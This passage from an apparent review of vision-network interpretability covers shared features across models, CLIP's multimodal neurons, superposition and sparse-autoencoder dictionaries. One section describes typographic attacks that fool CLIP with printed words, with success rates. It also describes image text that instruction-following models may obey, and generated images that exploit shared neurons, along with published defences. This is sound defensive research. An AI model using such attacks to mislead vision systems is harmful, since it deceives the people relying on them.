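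Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did so with a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained it on three vision networks at once: DINOv2, which learned without labels, SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and a ViT classifier trained on ImageNet labels. A code *z* computed from any one network had to reconstruct the activations of all three:

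loss = Σ_j ‖A_j − zD_j‖

A_j is network *j*'s activations, and D_j is its version of the dictionary. Of the 6,144 entries, over 1,000 were active about equally often in all three networks. An entry can be active equally often in two networks but on different images, so the team also counted how often it was active in all three at the same place in the same image. For roughly the hundred most important entries, this happened 50 to 80% of the time.

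This training rewards entries that work for every network, so it may exaggerate how much the networks share. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate dictionary on each network, only 23% of the shared entries had a close match in SigLIP's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in ViT's. They suggest that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses, but it could also have created some of them. A few entries were active only in DINOv2, including some for perspective and depth.

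Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, avoided this problem by choosing directions in each network separately. They used principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They tried to predict each component's activation from a weighted sum of another network's activations, and repeated this for every other network. The component's universality score was the median correlation between predicted and actual activations across those networks.

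Most of the more than 200,000 directions scored close to zero, even among networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A small minority scored close to one, including some in the deepest layers. Chen and Bonner then made the same predictions from brain scans of eight people who had viewed 872 of the same photographs. These predictions were most accurate for the universal directions. Untrained networks also shared directions, but these matched the brain much less well, so the stronger match depended on training.

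When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal directions, its similarity to the brain on a standard measure stayed about the same or rose slightly. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share a code that spreads information over a very large number of dimensions, and that traditional methods detect only the most prominent ones. A similarity measure with that limitation would change little when the other dimensions were removed, so Chen and Bonner's result doesn't mean that human vision uses only ten features.

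### Do more capable networks become more alike?

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network processes images and another text. Their evidence concerns which items a network treats as similar, not individual features. One measure finds the *k* photographs closest to a given photograph in a vision network, finds the *k* captions closest to its caption in a language network, and counts the overlap:

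score = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two lists of neighbours for item *i*, and n is the number of items. If each list has ten items and they share three, item *i* scores 0.3. With 1,024 items, unrelated networks would average about 0.01.

Some other measures give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that this happens because wider networks score higher by chance and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the images and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

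Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, correlated at 0.86 with the language network's ability. After the correction, that correlation fell to 0.45, while the neighbour score's stayed near 0.85. The more capable networks agreed better on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. The researchers concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge.

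*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it links all the items into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This score also generally rose with capability after the correction. When distances had to match closely, the trend flattened for both the local and the global measure. Networks seem to converge on which items belong together, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

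*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about, an objection that applies to all of these measures. The difficulty is known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs in response to horses and also to cows at dusk. It correlates with "horse", but even better with "horse or cow at dusk", and correlation alone doesn't show whether the responses to cows are errors. High-low frequency detectors would pose a similar puzzle about whether they detect object boundaries, but Schubert and colleagues found that they also respond within single objects.

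Two networks could agree perfectly about which pictures are neighbours and still have different features, because they could group pictures in the same way using different measurements. The Platonic hypothesis could therefore be largely right without helping engineers much to predict which features a network will learn.

### Are the unshared features the unreadable ones?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked people to interpret both shared and unshared features. For each of 162 vision networks, they calculated how similar the network's activations were for every pair of 22,248 photographs. They reduced each network's similarities to 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. The highest score was 0.54,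 while repeated analyses of a single network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied considerably between networks. Larger or more accurate networks did not score higher, which fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, although this test measured a different kind of similarity.

Online participants then looked at the 64 highest-weighted photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether they shared a kind of object or concept, an appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Dravid and colleagues found a similar split between neurons. As networks grew, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to have one coherent feature rose among those with a match in another network and fell among those without.

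Mahner and colleagues found that the unreadable dimensions contributed as much to a network's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. An explanation that covered only the shared, readable dimensions would therefore leave out a large part of what the network represents.

These dimensions are the first serious candidates for inexpressible features, though the ratings are far from proof. The participants chose among four labels after looking at photographs, without seeing synthetic images or tuning curves. High-low frequency detectors might have done badly on the same test, since a microphone, a hummingbird and a watermark have nothing obvious in common. A dimension may also mix several simple features, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate features stored in superposition.

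A dimension that is easy to interpret may also differ from the human concept it resembles. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared a network trained to classify photographs with people's judgements of similarity. The people relied mainly on what things were, while the network relied mainly on how they looked. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret and close to human ones, but a direct comparison showed that they only approximated the human dimensions and were less consistent.

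## What do the multimodal neurons in CLIP respond to?

Some of CLIP's neurons, called multimodal neurons, respond to a theme whether it appears as a photograph, a cartoon or a written word. OpenAI trained CLIP on captions, rather than the category labels used for InceptionV1 and AlexNet, and announced it in January 2021.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

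CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. During training, the program takes a batch of N pairs and scores the similarity of every image to every caption. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower the other N² − N. For image *i*, the error is

loss_i = −log [ exp(a·s_ii) / Σ_j exp(a·s_ij) ]

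Here s_ij is the similarity of image *i* to caption *j*, and a is a scale that training also adjusts. If a batch has three pairs, and a·s is 5 for an image's own caption and 2 and 1 for the other two, the fraction in brackets is about 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If the caption that scored 2 had also scored 5, the fraction would drop to just under a half and the loss would rise to 0.70. The program also computes this loss for each caption against all the images. CLIP's training used batches of 32,768 pairs.

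Radford and colleagues first tried to make the network predict each caption word for word, which is hard because people write many different things next to the same picture. This version learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted which words a caption contained, in any order. Matching whole captions to images was four times more efficient than the simpler version.

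Training CLIP to match images with captions rewards it for grouping images by theme. A caption about Spider-Man may accompany a film still, a page from a comic, a child in a costume or a lunchbox with the name printed on it. These images share few shapes or colours, but the image encoder must place them all near similar captions. A neuron that responds to all four makes that easier.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) give a similar explanation in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Language networks tend to learn features for topics, so an image encoder trained to match one has to learn visual versions of those features. The team also looked at an earlier version of CLIP trained to predict captions word by word, and its features seemed much the same. This suggests that pairing images with text matters more than the exact training task.

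Captions often repeat words that appear in their images. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) found writing in 55% of the images in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% if near matches count. A network that can read can often find the right caption without recognising any object. When Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on images that contained words from their captions, the models learned to read but lost most of their ability to classify ordinary images. The percentages may not hold for the original CLIP's training data, which is a different collection. LAION's makers also chose which pairs to keep using OpenAI's CLIP, which gives higher scores to images that contain the words of their captions.

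### Groupings that nobody had listed

Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a convolutional network. They studied neurons in its last convolutional layer by collecting feature visualizations, along with the images and the English words, drawn as pictures, that activated each neuron most. Many of these neurons respond to several kinds of image, so they added a term to the feature visualization objective that steered the synthetic image towards a chosen kind, such as faces, logos or text.

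Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders, to people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Other neurons respond to regions of the world. A typical one responds to a region's place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and well-known people, and to the region's location on an unlabelled world map. By a conservative count, about 4% of the neurons are regional. Dozens more respond to emotions. The surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even mostly covered ones, and to the written exclamation "OMG!". OpenAI's announcement of the research also lists three neurons that appear to count and one that responds to signs of digital alteration.

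Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons and judged that 76% had one interpretable theme. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample is small, the true share of single-theme neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

Most members of each group have ordinary names. "Spider" and "comic" are common words, and Radford and colleagues' list of queries probably contained both. But the grouping was unanticipated, and nobody had specified that one neuron should respond to spiders, a man in a red and blue suit and a printed word. The grouping had no established name, but "things to do with Spider-Man" describes it fairly well, and anyone can see the spiders, costumes and letters that activate the neuron.

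Some neurons can be described accurately with a list but are hard to sum up in a phrase. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suspect that the network joined these themes early in training, when it could not yet distinguish the similarly spelled words, but they have not ruled out coincidence.

### Measuring what one neuron responds to

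A label such as "Trump neuron" could easily rest on a few striking pictures, so Goh and colleagues tested it on images from the neuron's whole range of activation. They divided the range into equal bands and drew the same number of images from each, about 650 in all. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Donald Trump.

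The neuron responded more weakly to people and things associated with Trump than to Trump himself. The team searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone and compared the neuron's median responses. The order roughly followed how closely people would associate each figure with Trump, and his vice-president, Mike Pence, activated the neuron less than Trump did.

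Images connected with black and gay rights lowered the neuron's activation below zero. The original sample contained only four such images, so the team collected 20 more without looking at their activations. These reliably produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. The model later replaces negative values with zero, so this information may never reach the rest of the network.

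The method shows what share of the images at a given activation concern Trump, but it can't show what share of all pictures of Trump activate the neuron, because pictures of a rare subject are easily missed among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

The same procedure showed why top-activating images are not enough to identify what a neuron responds to. One of the network's Africa neurons responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Among more than 400 labelled images, the highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. The far more common medium activations came mostly from images of people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would have called the neuron a detector of national symbols and missed that it usually responds to ethnicity.

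### Could anyone have expected them?

Neuroscientists had found similar cells in people 16 years earlier. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, in epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. According to Caltech (2005), one patient's neuron responded to photographs and a caricature of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her as Catwoman and the letters of her name. Discover (2009) reports that in the team's first such study, 132 of 993 neurons responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to only one person or thing.

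The patients saw only about 100 pictures, so a cell that seems to stand for "only one" person may also respond to others whom nobody tested. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the best-known example, the Jennifer Aniston neuron, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. *A theory of the brain* mentions a neuron that responded to a spider and a snake but to no other animal. These cells respond to things that are associated with each other, much as CLIP's neurons do. CLIP has no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but Goh and colleagues found a *Friends* neuron that responds to her.

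Recent recordings suggest that fewer human neurons respond to both a picture and a name than the famous examples imply. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 cells responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them also responded to the written name of what it showed. The researchers call only those 86 "concept cells". Goh and colleagues avoid the term for CLIP's neurons because it might encourage people to read too much into them.

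Anyone who knew this work could have predicted that a capable vision system might contain a unit that responds to one person across photographs, drawings and text. It would have been much harder to predict which themes would get a neuron. Every CLIP model examined has a Trump neuron and an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom, which a Europe neuron appears to cover instead.

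### From neurons to answers

CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody chose before training. A user writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence that best matches the image. Goh and colleagues showed that the score is approximately a weighted sum:

score(text) ≈ Σ_i w_i(text) · x_i

Here x_i is the activation of neuron *i* in the last convolutional layer, and w_i is a weight that depends on the text. Researchers can use the largest weights to see which image features CLIP matches to a given sentence.

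For the feeling "intimate", the main terms were

intimate ≈ soft smile + heart − sick

with the weights omitted. The team tested such sums by taking the top neuron in each, raising its activation artificially while the network processed a blank image, and confirming that the score for the emotion word went up. They had also tidied the sums by hand, removing neurons that respond to pairs of words. OpenAI called the sum for "intimate" reductive, because subtracting sickness leaves out tender moments with a loved one who is ill.

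One of the stranger terms is a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, which contributes to "embarrassed". Each neuron in these sums is easy to describe, but the combination would have been hard to predict.

Even a few neurons carry a good deal of information. A simple classifier using an average of three neurons per category placed the right ImageNet label among its first five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is well below the 2012 network's result but far above the 0.5% expected by chance.

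Individual neurons do not account for everything CLIP can do, though. When OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, they noticed that it could often recognise San Francisco and sometimes even the neighbourhood. This evidence is anecdotal, but Radford and colleagues had also shown that CLIP could locate photographs precisely. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. The city did not seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspect that the network stores it as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

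### When a written word overrides the picture

Neuron 1330 in RN50x4 responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". If someone writes "$$$" over a photograph of a dog, CLIP may classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack, and someone can carry one out with just a pen and a piece of paper.

Researchers tested how often printed words could make a classifier built on CLIP's activations choose an intended category. They printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same places, which changed 7 to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the classifier chose the intended category, excluding photographs it had already put there without the added words. On the original photographs, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time.

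| Word added | Intended category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The team found the "shark" attack by trying short category names. They found the other three by searching for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. In those three cases, knowing what a neuron responds to let them predict how the system would fail. People who raise the objection about checking a learned system's decisions want this kind of prediction, and making it did not require the groupings to have names.

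Other groupings are offensive. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP's activations for pictures of written words. Among words that do not contain "terror", "Muslims" produced the activations closest to those for "Terrorist". Designers who wrote their own list of features would hardly have included these, so the harm comes from features that are unanticipated, even though people can easily see and describe them.

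Text in images still misleads newer systems. Many current models that answer questions about images use a CLIP encoder as their first stage. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26% on average when the pictures contained misleading text. According to *QuISE* (2026), the problem now extends beyond classification, because a model that follows instructions may also follow those written in the image.

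In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) have since traced CLIP's reading ability to specific parts of the network. They studied versions built on the vision transformer, which has largely replaced the convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Components called attention heads gather information from the patches into one further list, the class token. The researchers put a wrong word on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and trained simple classifiers to identify the word from the class token at each layer. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the last layer.

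For each head, they then calculated how much of its attention went to the patches with writing:

T = Σ_images (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from the highest score down and cut each head's connection to the class token. They kept a cut only if it made CLIP more accurate on the mislabelled photographs and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by less than one percentage point. The final set never exceeded 10.1% of the heads, and accuracy on the mislabelled photographs rose by up to 22 percentage points. In a separate test, they gradually raised and lowered the same heads' attention to the patches, and the attacks became more and less effective accordingly. This is good evidence that the heads cause the errors.

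The repaired model ignores writing, which makes it less useful for reading signs or labels. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the repair where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading, and they demonstrate it on a medical model that diagnoses skin lesions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applied a similar repair, also without retraining, to the encoders inside several leading vision-language models. The repaired models answered questions about images with misleading text substantially more accurately.

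### What the neurons do further on

Most of Goh and colleagues' evidence concerns what activates a neuron. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, asked what a neuron then does to the output. In CLIP's vision transformers, a neuron's direct contribution to the output is negligible, and switching one off shows little because others make up for it. They therefore calculated the contribution that passes from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output. For any one neuron, this effect mattered in fewer than 2% of images. It was also close to a single direction:

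effect_n(image) ≈ x_n(image) · r_n + b_n

The direction r_n and the constant b_n stay the same for every image, and only the strength x_n changes.

Each neuron pushes CLIP's output in a particular direction. CLIP's outputs for images and text are directly comparable, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each direction as a sum of the outputs for words or short descriptions. Many neurons combine unrelated things. One, for example, pushes the output towards stretch limousines and yachts as well as pinstriped suits.

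They used these overlaps to fool CLIP. For a pair of categories such as dog and deer, they looked for other concepts that shared neurons with "deer" and had an image generator add those concepts to pictures of dogs. On average, 22.7% of the pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 0.3% when they chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs, the rate was only 5% to 8%. The mixed neurons show that a neuron with a coherent set of top images may still affect the output in ways that those images don't suggest. This is compatible with the 76% that Goh and colleagues found, because the two teams studied different architectures and layers and asked different questions.

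### Images inside language models

If the themes come from language, a network trained only on text might already contain them. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, tested this with GPT-J, a language model that had never processed an image. They used a system that connects GPT-J to an image encoder trained without text, through a single layer of weights. Only this layer was trained to connect them, using captioned images.

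Pictures were translated into words inside GPT-J rather than in that layer. When the team looked up the words closest to the layer's outputs, those words matched the images no better than random ones did. One neuron in GPT-J responds to the parts of an image that show horses and makes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely in the caption.

The team then removed the neurons that contributed most to the first noun in each caption. Removing 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total, cut that noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers made little difference. Groupings that link a horse to racing and ponies therefore seem to form from text alone, and pictures can later activate them. This supports Goh and colleagues' view that language contributes much to CLIP's themes.

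Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, use "multimodal" in a slightly different sense, for features that respond to both images and typed text. CLIP's image encoder receives words as pictures of letters, while a language model receives them as text. They looked for these features in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures. Like Thasarathan and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder, and they examined the first 5,000 of the 131,072 entries in its dictionary. Another model described each entry twice, once from the images that activated it and once from the texts. The team counted an entry as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough.

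They found 132 multimodal entries, compared with 470 visual and 2,291 textual ones. The multimodal count depends heavily on how similar the descriptions have to be. The team required a similarity of 0.8, but a threshold of 0.7 gives 223 entries and 0.9 gives only 23. One of the two measures of similarity used CLIP's own text encoder, so any odd groupings in that encoder could have affected the count.

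## What does dictionary learning find that single neurons do not show?

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Some features, such as the one that lets CLIP recognise San Francisco, seem to have no neuron of their own. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the problem was apparent by 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found individual neurons in vision networks no easier to interpret than random weighted combinations of neurons.

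*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. A layer with two neurons turns each input into a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a graph with one neuron along each axis. A feature may point along an axis or diagonally. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers, so with suitable weights it can pick out a diagonal direction as easily as an axis.

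*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that diagonal directions are enough to make neurons polysemantic. If feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1), each has its own neuron. After both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, A raises both neurons by 0.71, while B lowers the first and raises the second by 0.71. Both neurons now respond to both features, but rotating the directions back separates the features with no loss of information. A polysemantic neuron is therefore good evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit to study, but weaker evidence of superposition, since the layer in this example has only as many features as neurons.

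### Three features in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0)  d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)  d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the layer adds its direction to the activation. To read feature 1, a neuron in the next layer multiplies the activation by d_1, number by number, and adds up the products. Ideally, the reading would be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. But d_1 and d_2 overlap by (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, so the reading for feature 1 drops by 0.5 when feature 2 is present. This effect is called interference, and it is the same for every pair of features here.

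| Features present | Activation | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, all the interference is negative, and the rule max(0, x) removes it. When two are present, each appears at half its true strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the next layer receives the same input as when none are present.

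The arrangement works well only if features seldom occur together. If each is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, then when one feature is present, another is too about 2% of the time. That rises to 75% if each is present in half of all images.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features of decreasing importance, made it compress them into two numbers, and trained it to recover the original five with

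x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, the columns of W are their directions and b is an adjustable constant for each feature. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by +0.31. The max(0, x) step alone does not remove this overlap, but a negative b can cancel small overlaps like it. A version of the network without the max(0, x) step never stored more features than it had dimensions.

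Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. Larger layers do have far more room, though, because the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, only 768 directions can be exactly at right angles, but *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a computer to spread 32,000 directions as evenly as it could. The largest overlap between any two was 0.066, compared with 0.5 in the example above.

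### From activations to a dictionary

If a layer stores features in superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions from the activations alone. Most start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every activation *a* is a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a = zD = Σ_i z_i d_i

Each row d_i of the dictionary D is a direction, and the code z gives each direction's strength. Under the conditions Fel and colleagues state, the dictionary has many more directions than there are dimensions, no two directions overlap much, and only a few strengths are nonzero.

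These conditions do not require a direction to mean anything to people, but some versions of the hypothesis add that each direction matches a concept people can understand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers usually assume this match, although meeting the three conditions does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property people can understand, but saw a drawback, since a network might discover something useful that nobody yet understands. On their view, a network could have features that people cannot express, and evidence is needed to show whether it does.

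The method for finding a dictionary is older than modern vision networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied it to photographs. They described each small patch I as a sum of patterns φ_i with strengths a_i, and looked for patterns that minimised

E = Σ (I − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty for using many patterns at once, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. One of their choices for S was log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, a single strength of 2 adds 1.61 to the penalty before weighting, while two strengths of 1.41, whose squares have the same sum, add 2.20. The program therefore tends to describe a patch with one well-chosen pattern.

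Olshausen and Field first tested the program on artificial images made from known parts, and it recovered the parts. They then had it learn 192 patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten nature photographs. Most of the patterns became small stripes and edges at various angles and scales, though nobody had told the program to look for edges. They closely resembled the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis did not produce such patterns.

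A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's activations instead of to pixels. Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best strengths for every new patch. A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that calculates them in one step, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation:

z = keep_k(W(a − b) + e)  â = zD + b

W contains the encoder's weights, b and e are adjustable constants, and keep_k sets everything to zero except the *k* largest positive values. Training adjusts W, b, e and the dictionary D to reduce the squared difference between a and â. Other versions use a penalty instead of the fixed limit *k*, as Olshausen and Field did.

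The three directions from the earlier example can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose W contains the same directions, both constants are zero, *k* is 1 and the activation is (0.8, 0.1). The encoder calculates scores of 0.8 for d_1, −0.31 for d_2 and −0.49 for d_3. It keeps only the highest, so the code is (0.8, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies d_1 by 0.8 and returns (0.8, 0), which misses the 0.1 and gives a squared error of 0.01. If it missed many activations in the same way, training would tilt d_1 slightly upwards. A person can then collect the images with the highest values of z_1 and try to say what they have in common, as with a neuron.

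### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues built their dictionary for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels or captions. It learned to match the outputs of a second copy of the network, including for image patches hidden from it. After training, researchers attach simple classifiers to DINOv2 for tasks such as naming objects or estimating distance.

In the version they studied, each image has 256 patch tokens, which are lists of 768 numbers, plus a class token and four register tokens. The registers don't correspond to any part of the image. Engineers added them because some patch tokens in earlier versions had unusually large values. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that these made up about 2.4% of patch tokens and tended to lie in plain areas of background. Registers give the network a separate place to store information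 about the whole image.

With every token from 1.4 million ImageNet images as a row of the table A, the team solved

minimise ‖A − ZD‖²

where the strengths in Z could not be negative and each token could use at most eight of the 32,000 directions. They also required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, because ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to produce different dictionaries each time they are trained. The result reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Whatever the network stores in the remainder is missing from the dictionary.

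A search of individual neurons would have missed almost all of these directions. The team measured how concentrated each direction is, on a scale where a direction along a single neuron scores 1 and a random direction scores about 0.20. The dictionary's directions scored only slightly above random. This is less surprising given that the numbers in a transformer's tokens are not neurons in the same sense as InceptionV1's channels. A convolutional network applies max(0, x) to each channel separately, which makes features more likely to line up with channels. Elhage and colleagues note that the main stream of activations in a transformer has no such step, so one could rotate all the directions and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes.

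To decide which directions to examine, Fel and colleagues ranked them by their importance for a task. The scores of a simple classifier are Y = AWᵀ, where W now stands for the classifier's weights. Replacing A with ZD gives

Y ≈ Z(DWᵀ)

so the importance of a direction for a category is its average strength multiplied by its entry in DWᵀ. This ranking requires no human judgement. The descriptions that follow do, since the team wrote them after looking at the images and regions where the top-ranked directions were active.

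### Features that respond everywhere except on the object

For many ImageNet categories, one of the most important directions was active on the object, as expected, and another was active almost everywhere else. In a picture of a rabbit on grass, the second direction responds to the grass and not to the rabbit, but if someone removes the rabbit, the response disappears. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features, a name David Bau suggested.

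| Type of feature | On the rabbit | On grass, with a rabbit in the picture | On grass, with no rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit detector | active | inactive | inactive |
| Background detector | inactive | active | active |
| "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits | inactive | active | inactive |

To tell the last two apart, the team hid random parts of each picture and recorded how the feature's activation changed, using 8,000 masked copies for each explanation. The method, called RISE, gives each position *i* the score

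score_i = average of f(x ⊙ m) over all masks m that leave position *i* visible

Here x ⊙ m is the masked picture and f is the feature's activation. Suppose an "Elsewhere" feature has an activation of 10 whenever the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, and each region is visible in half of the masks. The rabbit's position scores 10, while a patch of grass scores 5 because the rabbit is visible in only half of the masks that leave the grass visible. The map is brightest on the rabbit, where the feature itself is inactive. Fel and colleagues consistently found this pattern in their examples.

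A rabbit's "Elsewhere" feature activates on patches of grass, but it depends on the rabbit. This is possible because a transformer's attention heads move information between patches, so a token for a patch of grass can carry information about the whole scene. An ordinary heatmap doesn't show this dependence. It colours each patch by the feature's activation there, and viewers naturally assume that the feature describes the patches that light up. An inspector might conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass and predict that it will fail on a rabbit indoors, which would probably be wrong.

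A classifier would use these features because it averages the patch tokens and combines the result with the class token. If a rabbit covers 26 of the 256 patches, a feature that is fully active only on the rabbit contributes about a tenth of its strength to the average, while the "Elsewhere" feature contributes about nine-tenths. Fel and colleagues add that evidence spread over the background would survive if something hid part of the animal. But DINOv2 learned its features before anyone attached this classifier, so neither point explains why the features arose.

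The team reads the features as a learned negation, "not the object, but the object exists". The masking supports "the object exists" better than "not the object". It shows that the response depends on the rabbit, but the response might mean only that there is a rabbit somewhere in the picture. Patches on the rabbit may contain the same information without showing it in the code, because each token can use only eight directions and more specific rabbit features may fill them. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for negation "suggestive" and mention distributed evidence as another interpretation. They describe the pattern as widespread and illustrate it with rabbits, foxes and cats, but do not count the categories that have it.

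"Elsewhere" features are the clearest unanticipated features in the study. They mark a background patch because of an object somewhere else in the image, which nothing in engineers' designed vocabularies of edges, textures, parts and attributes did. Engineers had long used context, such as the tendency of cars to be on roads, but that kind of context concerns what the background looks like. The features also had no name until Bau suggested one. They can still be put into words, since one sentence describes them well enough to predict when they will respond. People can also perceive what is involved, because anyone can see the rabbit and the grass.

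### Boundaries and depth

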